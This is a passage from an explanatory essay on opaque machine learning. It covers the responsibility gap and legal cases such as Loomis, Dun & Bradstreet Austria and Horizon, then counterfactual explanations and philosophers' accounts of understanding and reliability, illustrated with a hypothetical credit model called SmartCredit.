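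All four barriers can arise even when people can follow the procedure. Companies could lower them by keeping better records of who decided what, and legislators could help by making some licence terms unenforceable.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause a problem that better records would not solve. His argument has five steps:

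1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its data and experience, so the manufacturer cannot predict it or check what the machine has learned for errors.
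4. Operators often cannot supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or works where no expert is available.
5. Some harm therefore results from behaviour that nobody controlled well enough to be responsible for.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He adds that people will have to change their moral practices and laws, because they will not give up learning machines, which can do work that simpler programs cannot.

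In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait.

The lifts keep learning after installation, whereas SmartCredit's weights are fixed once training ends, so the bank can test the finished model for as long as it likes. In SmartCredit's case, the third step therefore depends on opacity alone. Matthias would accept this, since he thinks testing is the only way to find out what any neural network has learned. But a bank that has tested its model may know how often it fails and for which applicants, and these are surely among the relevant facts. Matthias answers that a statistic is no guarantee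 against error and so cannot settle who is responsible. By that standard, a surgeon who knows that 2 per cent of patients die in an operation would not have enough control to be responsible for performing it.

The main reply to Matthias is that the people who deploy a system answer for it, even if they can't trace its outputs, because they decide whether to use it, for which tasks, and with what checks. Matthias comes close to this view in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. But he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait.

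*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends a similar position, mainly for armed forces. Wood and Rebera argue that people of good character and judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they have a minimum knowledge of what it does. In their example, a system wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. If a human operator has to decide what to do next, she can look at the video and see the mistake. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, perhaps nobody will be able to stop it. On the deployment view, whoever handed that decision to the weapon must answer for the result.

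The reply works well for compensation. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. But the law has long made employers pay for harm done by their employees, and manufacturers for harm done by defective products, without proof that they could have foreseen it in detail. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who had been refused a loan.

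The reply works less well for blame. If the bank tested SmartCredit carefully and watched its results, perhaps nobody deserves blame for Lucie's 550. The same can be true when a careful doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, and Matthias himself observes that society already bears the losses from accidents that are nobody's fault. Learning machines may make such cases more common.

The bank might also accept full responsibility and still be unable to give Lucie a reason. It could explain why it bought and tested SmartCredit, but not why her score was 550. Whether the bank had then met its duty would depend on what the law accepts as a reason.

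### State v. Loomis

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted very little explanation of a machine's output in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial system that Rudin later compared with her three rules. The scores put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not properly challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

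The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal records behind them. However, it required future reports to warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest they rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

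The court let a judge consider a score produced by a procedure that neither the judge nor the defendant could examine, provided that the judge could justify the sentence without it. This leaves the judge accountable, but the condition is hard to enforce, because no one can easily tell how much a high score influenced a judge who gives other reasons. The warnings give a judge a reason to be cautious, but not a way to work out how far a particular score is wrong or in which direction. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

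The secrecy in *Loomis* was commercial, and the company could have ended it by publishing its formula. The case therefore has little bearing on deep learning, but it shows that a court might not require procedural transparency even when a company could provide it.

### Counterfactual explanations

European law appears to require more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such decisions because a contract requires them or the person has consented, that person may contest the result, give her own view and ask for a human to intervene. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

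Lawyers disagreed about what this meant. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding in itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that people had no such right, only a more limited right to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information would not be meaningful unless it helped people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

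Later that year Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give without interpreting their models. A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the outcome to change. They thought it could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

Suppose Lucie earns €30,000 a year and owes €6,000 on her credit cards, and the bank lends only to people who score at least 600. The bank runs SmartCredit on altered copies of her file and finds that, in this range, each extra €1,000 of income adds 5 points and each €1,000 cut from her debt adds 10. Lucie needs 50 more points, which she could get by earning more, owing less, or both.

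Wachter and her colleagues recommend the change that alters the file least. To compare changes in income with changes in debt, they divide each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies between people. Suppose this is €8,000 for income and €2,000 for debt.

| Altered file | Score | Distance from Lucie's file |
|---|---|---|
| Income €40,000, debt €6,000 | 550 + 50 = 600 | 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 |
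| Income €30,000, debt €1,000 | 550 + 50 = 600 | 5,000/2,000 = 2.5 |
| Income €36,000, debt €4,000 | 550 + 30 + 20 = 600 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 |

The first file is the closest, so the bank tells Lucie that she would have got the loan if she had earned €40,000. With many features, the bank would use a program to search for the file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is the real file, y′ is the score she needs and d is the distance. The program increases λ, which penalises missing the target, until the altered file scores close enough to 600.

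A counterfactual explanation has an important advantage over a surrogate, which is a simpler model. The bank has run SmartCredit itself on the altered file, so what it says about the result is true of SmartCredit. A counterfactual explanation can also reveal effects that Shapley values hide, such as those hidden when both inputs to network A or B were 1. But it too would be the same for both networks, so it would not show which procedure had produced the output.

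The bank also has a lot of freedom to choose a counterfactual. If it measured debt in a group where the usual variation was €5,000, paying off €5,000 would have a distance of only 1, and the bank would tell Lucie about her debt instead of her income. It could leave out a change that would embarrass it, such as unfollowing the French film fans. And Lucie could follow the bank's advice and still be turned down. If she changed jobs to earn more, her shorter time with her employer might lower her score, or the bank might have retrained SmartCredit by the time she applied again.

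Such an explanation is most useful for contesting a decision. If Lucie already earns €42,000, she can see that the bank has the wrong figure. If the bank tells her she would have got the loan without the French film fans, she can argue that they should not matter.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument over the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

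The GDPR's rules could still apply to the score even though another company had made the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had ruled that producing a score counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

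An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

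The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from explaining them. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the assessment that led to her being refused.

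The CJEU added that the Austrian court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not mention Wachter and her colleagues.

Such an explanation may not describe the procedure actually applied. Dun & Bradstreet may have used a formula that its staff could summarise, but nobody at Lucie's bank can summarise SmartCredit's procedure. The bank could tell her what would have changed the outcome, but this describes how the output depends on the input, not how the model gets from one to the other. If courts accept this, European law will have replaced procedural transparency with a kind of explanation that banks can give even for an opaque model. If courts instead require a description of the procedure, banks may have to choose models they can describe.

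The ruling also affects who can check an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian law generally blocked access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU ruled out a blanket exception of this kind. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority could check a counterfactual explanation without understanding the model, by running the altered file. This would show whether the bank's statement was true, but not whether the bank had chosen a convenient counterfactual.

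### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules cover solely automated decisions and scores that others rely on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions people make with help from an AI system. A person can ask for an explanation if the system is on the act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness, and she believes the decision significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then clearly explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

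Article 86 may be easier to satisfy than the CJEU's ruling. If a loan officer had refused Lucie after considering her score of 550 and her payslips, the officer could describe how much the score had counted and what else had mattered. Article 86 does not expressly require the officer to explain how SmartCredit produced the score.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue about whether the delay covers it. But it depends on the same high-risk category,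 and people will probably find it hard to rely on before December 2027.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A person accused of a crime may have more reason than a rejected borrower to demand an explanation of a computer's output, but English law has required less. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had worked properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it is not. If a defendant produces evidence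 of a fault, the side relying on the computer must prove that it worked.

At about the same time, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting after Horizon showed money missing. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

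One of Horizon's faults came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze, so she pressed the Enter key several times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so its records showed £32,000 and she appeared to be £24,000 short. Anyone who saw only the balance could have wrongly concluded that she had taken the money.

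Before her trial, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. A court jailed her for theft in 2010, while she was pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds of other people by statute in 2024.

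Defendants could overcome the presumption only with evidence of faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Many also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the software in their cases. Horizon was a written program, and its engineers could trace the Dalmellington shortfall to a particular fault once they looked for it. But this did not help defendants, because neither the law nor the Post Office made anyone look. The case strongly supports the weak reading of the change that deep learning brought.

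The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 and collected evidence until 15 April. It proposed to cover outputs that software generates, including AI, but to exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the review on its page as a closed call for evidence and promised a summary of the responses "in due course".

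American judges have been considering a rule that starts from the opposite assumption. The committee that advises on the Federal Rules of Evidence published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, a machine's output that would count as expert opinion if a person had given it. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The Department of Justice's representative voted against publishing the draft. Even if the committee and all the other bodies whose approval is needed agree, Rule 707 would not take effect before December 2027 on the usual timetable.

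### Presuming that a trained model works

For a written program such as Horizon, "working correctly" has a fairly clear meaning. The program should add up a branch's transactions, and if it records one transfer four times, it has gone wrong. For a trained model, the phrase is ambiguous. Suppose the police use a face recognition system to compare a security camera image with a million photographs, and it returns one man's name. The computer may calculate every weighted sum correctly and still name the wrong man. A court could correctly presume that the computer worked and learn almost nothing about whether the man was at the scene.

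The court would need to know how often the system makes mistakes with pictures like this one. If it wrongly matches one photograph in 100,000, a search of a million photographs will produce about ten false matches. A match would then be a reason to investigate the man, but poor evidence against him on its own. The error rate might also be higher for dark pictures or for some groups of people, so an average might mislead the court.

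PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argued in its response to the review that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date. The police and courts increasingly use systems whose outputs express probabilities. According to the group, these include systems that identify suspects and generative AI that writes witness statements and crime reports.

There is a practical argument for keeping some presumption. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in high-volume cases such as driving offences, and courts could not hear experts about the same software thousands of times. But an independent body could test each version of a system once, publish its error rates under different conditions, and leave the court to decide whether the conditions in the case were similar. This would be closer to calibrating an instrument than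 to the present rule. It would also have helped the sub-postmasters, if the Post Office had been required to disclose any faults discovered later.

The presumption should therefore not carry over to trained models, though it was hardly safe for programs written by people either. Horizon's victims needed access to records that already existed, whereas someone accused on the basis of a trained model may need tests that nobody has done, because even the model's owner may not know where it fails. Rule 707 would require evidence of reliability, which a court can demand for either kind of program. It would not require anyone to read the model's weights, and reading them would not show where the model fails.

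### Mystery as an excuse

Owners may also benefit if people believe that nobody could explain a model. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue that researchers and journalists often present deep learning as both magical and extremely accurate. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called its success "still a kind of magic", and a reporter who saw genius in one of AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol. They argue that this way of talking puts the systems beyond criticism and lets their makers ask, "how could we have known?"

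Campolo and Crawford's most worrying example is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The network was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, while human judges recruited online were right 61 and 54 per cent of the time. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation, and drew attention away from how the researchers had chosen the photographs and whether anyone should make such guesses at all. The high accuracy did not show what the network had detected, as was also true of the network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals.

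Campolo and Crawford show that people talk about deep learning in this way, but not that any company has escaped liability because of it. In the legal cases, owners mostly used other defences. Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, the maker of COMPAS kept its method confidential, and the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. Misplaced confidence in Horizon's accuracy did far more harm to the sub-postmasters than any sense of mystery. The charge is also awkward because it is often true that nobody fully understands a deep network, and a bank that admits this is more honest with Lucie than one that invents a reason for her score.

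But the admission does not excuse the bank. If nobody can explain SmartCredit's scores, the bank knew or should have found out before it used them to refuse people loans. It could have chosen a model it could explain, or had an employee review each refusal. The CJEU has ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, so a bank in the EU that cannot give Lucie an adequate explanation may be breaking the law by using SmartCredit in this way.

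## Learning from a model and trusting it without following it

A bank that cannot follow SmartCredit's procedure might still learn from the model why some borrowers fail to repay, and have good reason to believe its scores. Philosophers have examined both possibilities mainly in science, where researchers adopted opaque models quickly and can often check the results by other means.

### Link uncertainty

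Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, begins with a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put coins of two kinds on a grid to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the coins form separate clusters, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours differ from it.

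The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but it doesn't establish that they ever did. When Schelling introduced it, nobody had evidence that such preferences had driven people's moves in real cities, and researchers found some only years later. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model with the phenomenon people want to understand, and tracking every coin in Schelling's model would not have supplied that evidence.

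Sullivan argues that deep networks are in the same position, and compares three that are about equally opaque. One, from 2017, classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they decide which moles to test largely by eye. She thinks they can therefore use the network to understand why a mole needs attention, and perhaps to discover visual signs they had missed.

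The network that Wang and Kosinski trained to guess sexual orientation from faces is at the other extreme. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91 per cent of the time, and the lesbian from a pair of women 83 per cent of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they acknowledged that the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which those hormones do not explain, and Sullivan cites other research that counts against the theory. Although the network was accurate, nobody learned from it why people differ in sexual orientation.

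Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, falls between these extremes. It predicted many conditions, including schizophrenia, better than competing models, but did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that a test in the file is a weak predictor of who will develop it. If so, the model was tracking doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the disease.

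Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding, because the networks are equally opaque but people learn different amounts from them. She makes an exception for someone who knows only a model's inputs and outputs. But the people who train a network know how they trained it, and she thinks they can learn enough about the rest from indirect methods such as saliency maps.

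The comparison supports only half of this conclusion. If two plants grow in the same poor soil and only the watered one thrives, water matters, but better soil might have helped both. The melanoma network is also a weaker example than it looks. In 2018 some of its developers reported that it seemed more likely to classify a mole as cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, because training photographs with rulers were more likely to show cancers. Doctors had excellent evidence linking the appearance of moles to cancer, but that evidence did not show that the network relied on appearance.

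Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* repeats an objection he first made with Tim Räz, that Sullivan's examples may show how something could happen, or suggest what to study next, but do not explain why it actually happens. Sullivan had also compared deep learning to a climate model that needs factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, where the scientist need not know how the computer works them out. Beisbart and Räz rejected the comparison because the scientist does know what a factorial is, whereas nobody can say briefly what a deep network computes.

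A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 shows how the two obstacles interact. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, whose rules people could read, included a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients because it might contain similar mistakes that nobody could see.

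Sullivan could fairly call the asthma rule a gap in the link between model and disease, but the researchers found it by reading a model. Opacity is one cause of link uncertainty when people need to know what a model has learned before they can tell which evidence about the world is missing.

### Beisbart's conditions for explanatory understanding

Beisbart asks what else a person would need. He imagines a scientist who trains a network without using much knowledge of its subject, runs it, and gets a correct prediction. To understand why the predicted event happens, she would have to meet five conditions:

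- She has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event and contains something explanatory, such as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant detail.
- The explanation is true, or at least fits the central facts.
- She accepts it.
- She can use it, for instance to infer what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.
- She has good reason to accept it.

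His main example is a group of networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather, using almost no knowledge of meteorology. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European simulation, and later networks have outperformed such simulations. Beisbart reconstructs a forecast of this kind as an argument with two premises. The first is that temperature, pressure and other variables had certain values on Monday. The second is that the atmosphere behaves so that the network's function correctly turns Monday's values into Tuesday's. The conclusion is that the variables will have the forecast values on Tuesday.

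The second premise may well be true, but it includes no law, cause or mechanism. It might break down into statements that do, in which case the network would contain an explanation, but the scientist does not know whether it does. Programmers of a weather simulation, by contrast, put in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general and also explain how water flows through a pipe.

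Because the first condition is in doubt, the scientist has trouble meeting the others too. She can believe that the network contains a correct explanation, much as someone can trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing himself. But she cannot draw conclusions from an explanation she has never seen. She could rerun the network with different inputs and read the results, but Beisbart doubts that this counts, because people usually want to know what they understand without a machine's help.

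Researchers have sometimes found an explanation inside a network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets. Using a program that searches for short formulas, they then showed that the network had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out".

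He also argues that strong evidence for the link would not be enough. Meteorologists might have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the atmosphere without knowing whether it contains anything that explains them. He thinks the problem is that people lack a description of what the network does in terms of its subject. This differs from opacity in Humphreys's original sense, because a simulation can have far too many steps to check and still contain known laws. People lack such a description for SmartCredit too, and a long record of correct scores would not provide one.

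People can still learn about causes by comparing many runs of a model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this with a trained model of the Earth's surface temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included human influence on the planet's energy balance, but not when they left it out. This supports the conclusion that people caused at least some of the warming. The inference is sound only if the input that researchers change is not correlated with another, unrecorded cause. If the bank removed the French film fans from Lucie's file and her score rose, that entry might only have indicated that she had recently been a student, which her file did not mention. To rule this out, the bank would already have to know a good deal about borrowers.

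Sullivan and Beisbart agree that an opaque model can help people learn about the world, as long as they go on to investigate the world. They disagree about whether to credit the model for the resulting understanding. Beisbart has the better case if understanding requires an explanation, since opacity prevents people from finding out whether the model contains one. Sullivan's claim is easier to defend if the model only has to reveal a connection that people can study.

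### Models that suggest what to investigate

For much scientific work it may not matter who is right. Duede relies on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If a dream suggests a structure to chemists and they then confirm it in the laboratory, they don't ask whether the dream was reliable. Similarly, he argues, a network's opacity doesn't weaken a finding if scientists use the network only to decide what to investigate, and then justify the finding in some other way.

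His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with geometric quantities, such as the volume of the curved space around it, and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know how. In 2021 a team of mathematicians and AI researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the signature and the geometric quantities were probably connected.

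The team then measured how strongly the predictions depended on each quantity, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, which they called the slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. After constructing knots that broke their first version, they proved that

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

for every knot K of the type called hyperbolic. Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes, and c is a fixed number. The slope can therefore differ from twice the signature, but only within a limit set by the shape of that space.

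Nobody needs to trust the network to believe the theorem, because the proof does not rely on it. A critic might object that measuring the network's sensitivity was already a way of looking inside it. Duede replies that the mathematicians understood all the inputs anyway and could have found the important ones more slowly, by trying different combinations.

Duede's other case, aftershock forecasting, turned out to be less straightforward. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the largest change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions.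 Duede concludes that the network had "profound implications" for understanding earthquakes, and that seismologists can test the improved theory without the network.

In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a single unit with two weights did just as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. The unit used only the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The network's success was therefore weak evidence that it had detected any subtle physics. This does not refute Duede's principle, since other scientists found the simpler model by ordinary methods and nobody had to accept a theory just because it came from the network. But it shows that opacity can hinder discovery as well. If seismologists could have seen what the network was doing, they might have realised much sooner how little of its complexity mattered.

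### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and their folded shapes largely determine what they do. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, the organisers tested prediction methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories had determined but not yet published, so no team could have trained on the answers. AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

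Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A public database now contains more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions. A version released in 2024 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. Biologists routinely use the predictions, for example to interpret their experimental data.

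Duede gives protein folding as an example of a field where opacity does matter, because scientists treat the network's output as a finding. In practice, they treat it both as a finding and as a hypothesis. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with data from X-ray crystallography. Many matched closely, but some were wrong in places even though AlphaFold had assigned them very high confidence. The team recommended using the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", which would place them in the context of discovery. But laboratories will never check most of the 200 million shapes, so anyone who relies on an unchecked one is treating it as a finding supported only by AlphaFold's reliability.

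AlphaFold also illustrates how a model can be reliable without explaining what it predicts. It predicts a protein's shape, which biologists may use to explain how a drug works, but it does not show how or why the chain folds into that shape. According to the database's guidance, AlphaFold has not been validated for predicting the effects of mutations, and it may return a normal shape for a protein that a mutation would cause to unfold. On Beisbart's account, someone who understands why a protein folds as it does should be able to infer what would happen if the sequence were slightly different, but a biologist who has only AlphaFold often can't.

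### Durán's indicators of reliability

According to Durán's computational reliabilism, someone can be justified in believing an unchecked output without showing how the algorithm produced it, as long as the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

For Durán, a good record is not enough to make a machine "reliable." The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows why. A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with one before faulty software gave a patient a massive overdose in 1986. The software had been unreliable all along, despite the clinic's good record. Durán points to inadequate testing, cryptic error messages, and the lack of a separate mechanism to stop an overdose, all problems that people could have discovered before anyone was hurt.

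He calls such signs reliability indicators, and divides them into three types:

- Technical performance: how well the algorithm does on tests, how it handles errors, how its developers collected the data, and whether the techniques they used have worked before.
- Scientific practice: how well the algorithm fits the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field.
- Social construction: whether scientists and other communities accept the algorithm and its results after debating, testing and replicating them.

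Faults in scientific practice are the easiest to overlook. For example, the developers of a medical model have to decide what counts as health. A definition based on normal body measurements is easy to program but may not suit a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful. A model may also be reliable only in some places. Hospitals in the United States had some success with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

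Wu and Zhang claimed that their network could recognise criminals from their faces, and it did well on the first type of indicator. They even announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. Durán compares them to followers of Ptolemy, whose astronomy predicted the positions of the planets accurately although he was wrong about how they moved. The network fails on scientific practice, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with the distance between a person's eyes. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that the network succeeded because the non-criminals were more often smiling.

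Durán holds that no single indicator settles whether an algorithm is reliable, and admits that indicators may conflict, but he does not say how to weigh them against one another. Yet in the case of the faces, he lets a failure on the second type outweigh an excellent result on the first. In less absurd cases, a company could cite its test scores while its critics cited the lack of a theory, and a court could not use his account to decide between them. If the lack of a theory can outweigh test scores, AlphaFold might also count as unreliable, since nobody has a full theory of how it gets from sequences to shapes. Durán could reply that AlphaFold at least fits what biologists know about proteins, and that laboratories keep confirming its predictions.

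### Reliable for which cases

Durán also takes the face network's score of 0.954 to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly, but the score measures how often the network would rate a randomly chosen criminal's photograph above a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Wu and Zhang reported the share of correct classifications separately, as 89.5 per cent.

Suppose that a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the people who have some property and 95 per cent of those who don't. In a group of 10,000 people, 1 per cent have the property. The classifier finds 95 of these 100 people. It also wrongly picks out 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. It therefore makes 590 positive calls, of which only 95, or about 16 per cent, are right. In general, if p is the share of people who have the property, the share of positive calls that are right is

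0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

| Share who have the property | Positive calls that are right | All calls that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 68 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 16 per cent | 95 per cent |

The classifier gives true outputs 95 per cent of the time in every row, so it meets Durán's working definition of a reliable algorithm in all of them. Yet in the last row, a positive call is probably wrong, while a negative call is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A useless program that answered "no" for everyone would be right 99 per cent of the time overall.

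The problem doesn't show up in Wu and Zhang's collection, because about 39 per cent of their photographs showed criminals. In a collection like that, more than 92 per cent of the people this imaginary classifier labelled as criminals would be criminals. Police who used it on a crowd at a railway station would mostly stop innocent people, even if it classified criminals and non-criminals as accurately as it had in the laboratory.

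People should therefore state reliability for a particular kind of output in a particular class of cases. Reliabilism faced this difficulty before anyone applied it to computers, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called it the generality problem in 1998. Any process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and it may be reliable under one description but not under another. SmartCredit may be reliable across all applicants, less reliable for those in their twenties, and less reliable still for those in their twenties who have recently moved to the country. The people in the narrowest class resemble Lucie most, but that class contains the fewest past borrowers, so the bank knows least about SmartCredit's reliability there. Durán can accept this, since he allows that reliability may be local, but somebody then has to choose the class and defend the choice, which an applicant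 can dispute without seeing the model's weights.

Sometimes the relevant class has very few members. Astronomers have imaged the surroundings of only two black holes, so they cannot measure how often a method gets such images right by comparing many of them with the truth. They have to test it on simulated black holes instead, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* points out that scientists do not fully understand those simulations either. If the simulated plasma behaves differently from real plasma, a model could pass every test and still mislead astronomers. Reading its weights would not reveal the error, because the model would have learned exactly what astronomers gave it.

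### Why a track record may not be enough

Duede argues that past success can mislead people even when they have chosen the right class. In many fields, extreme events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Test data may include many unusual cases and still miss the kind that comes next. A lender that tested its model only on years of steady growth would learn little about the model's errors in a financial crisis.

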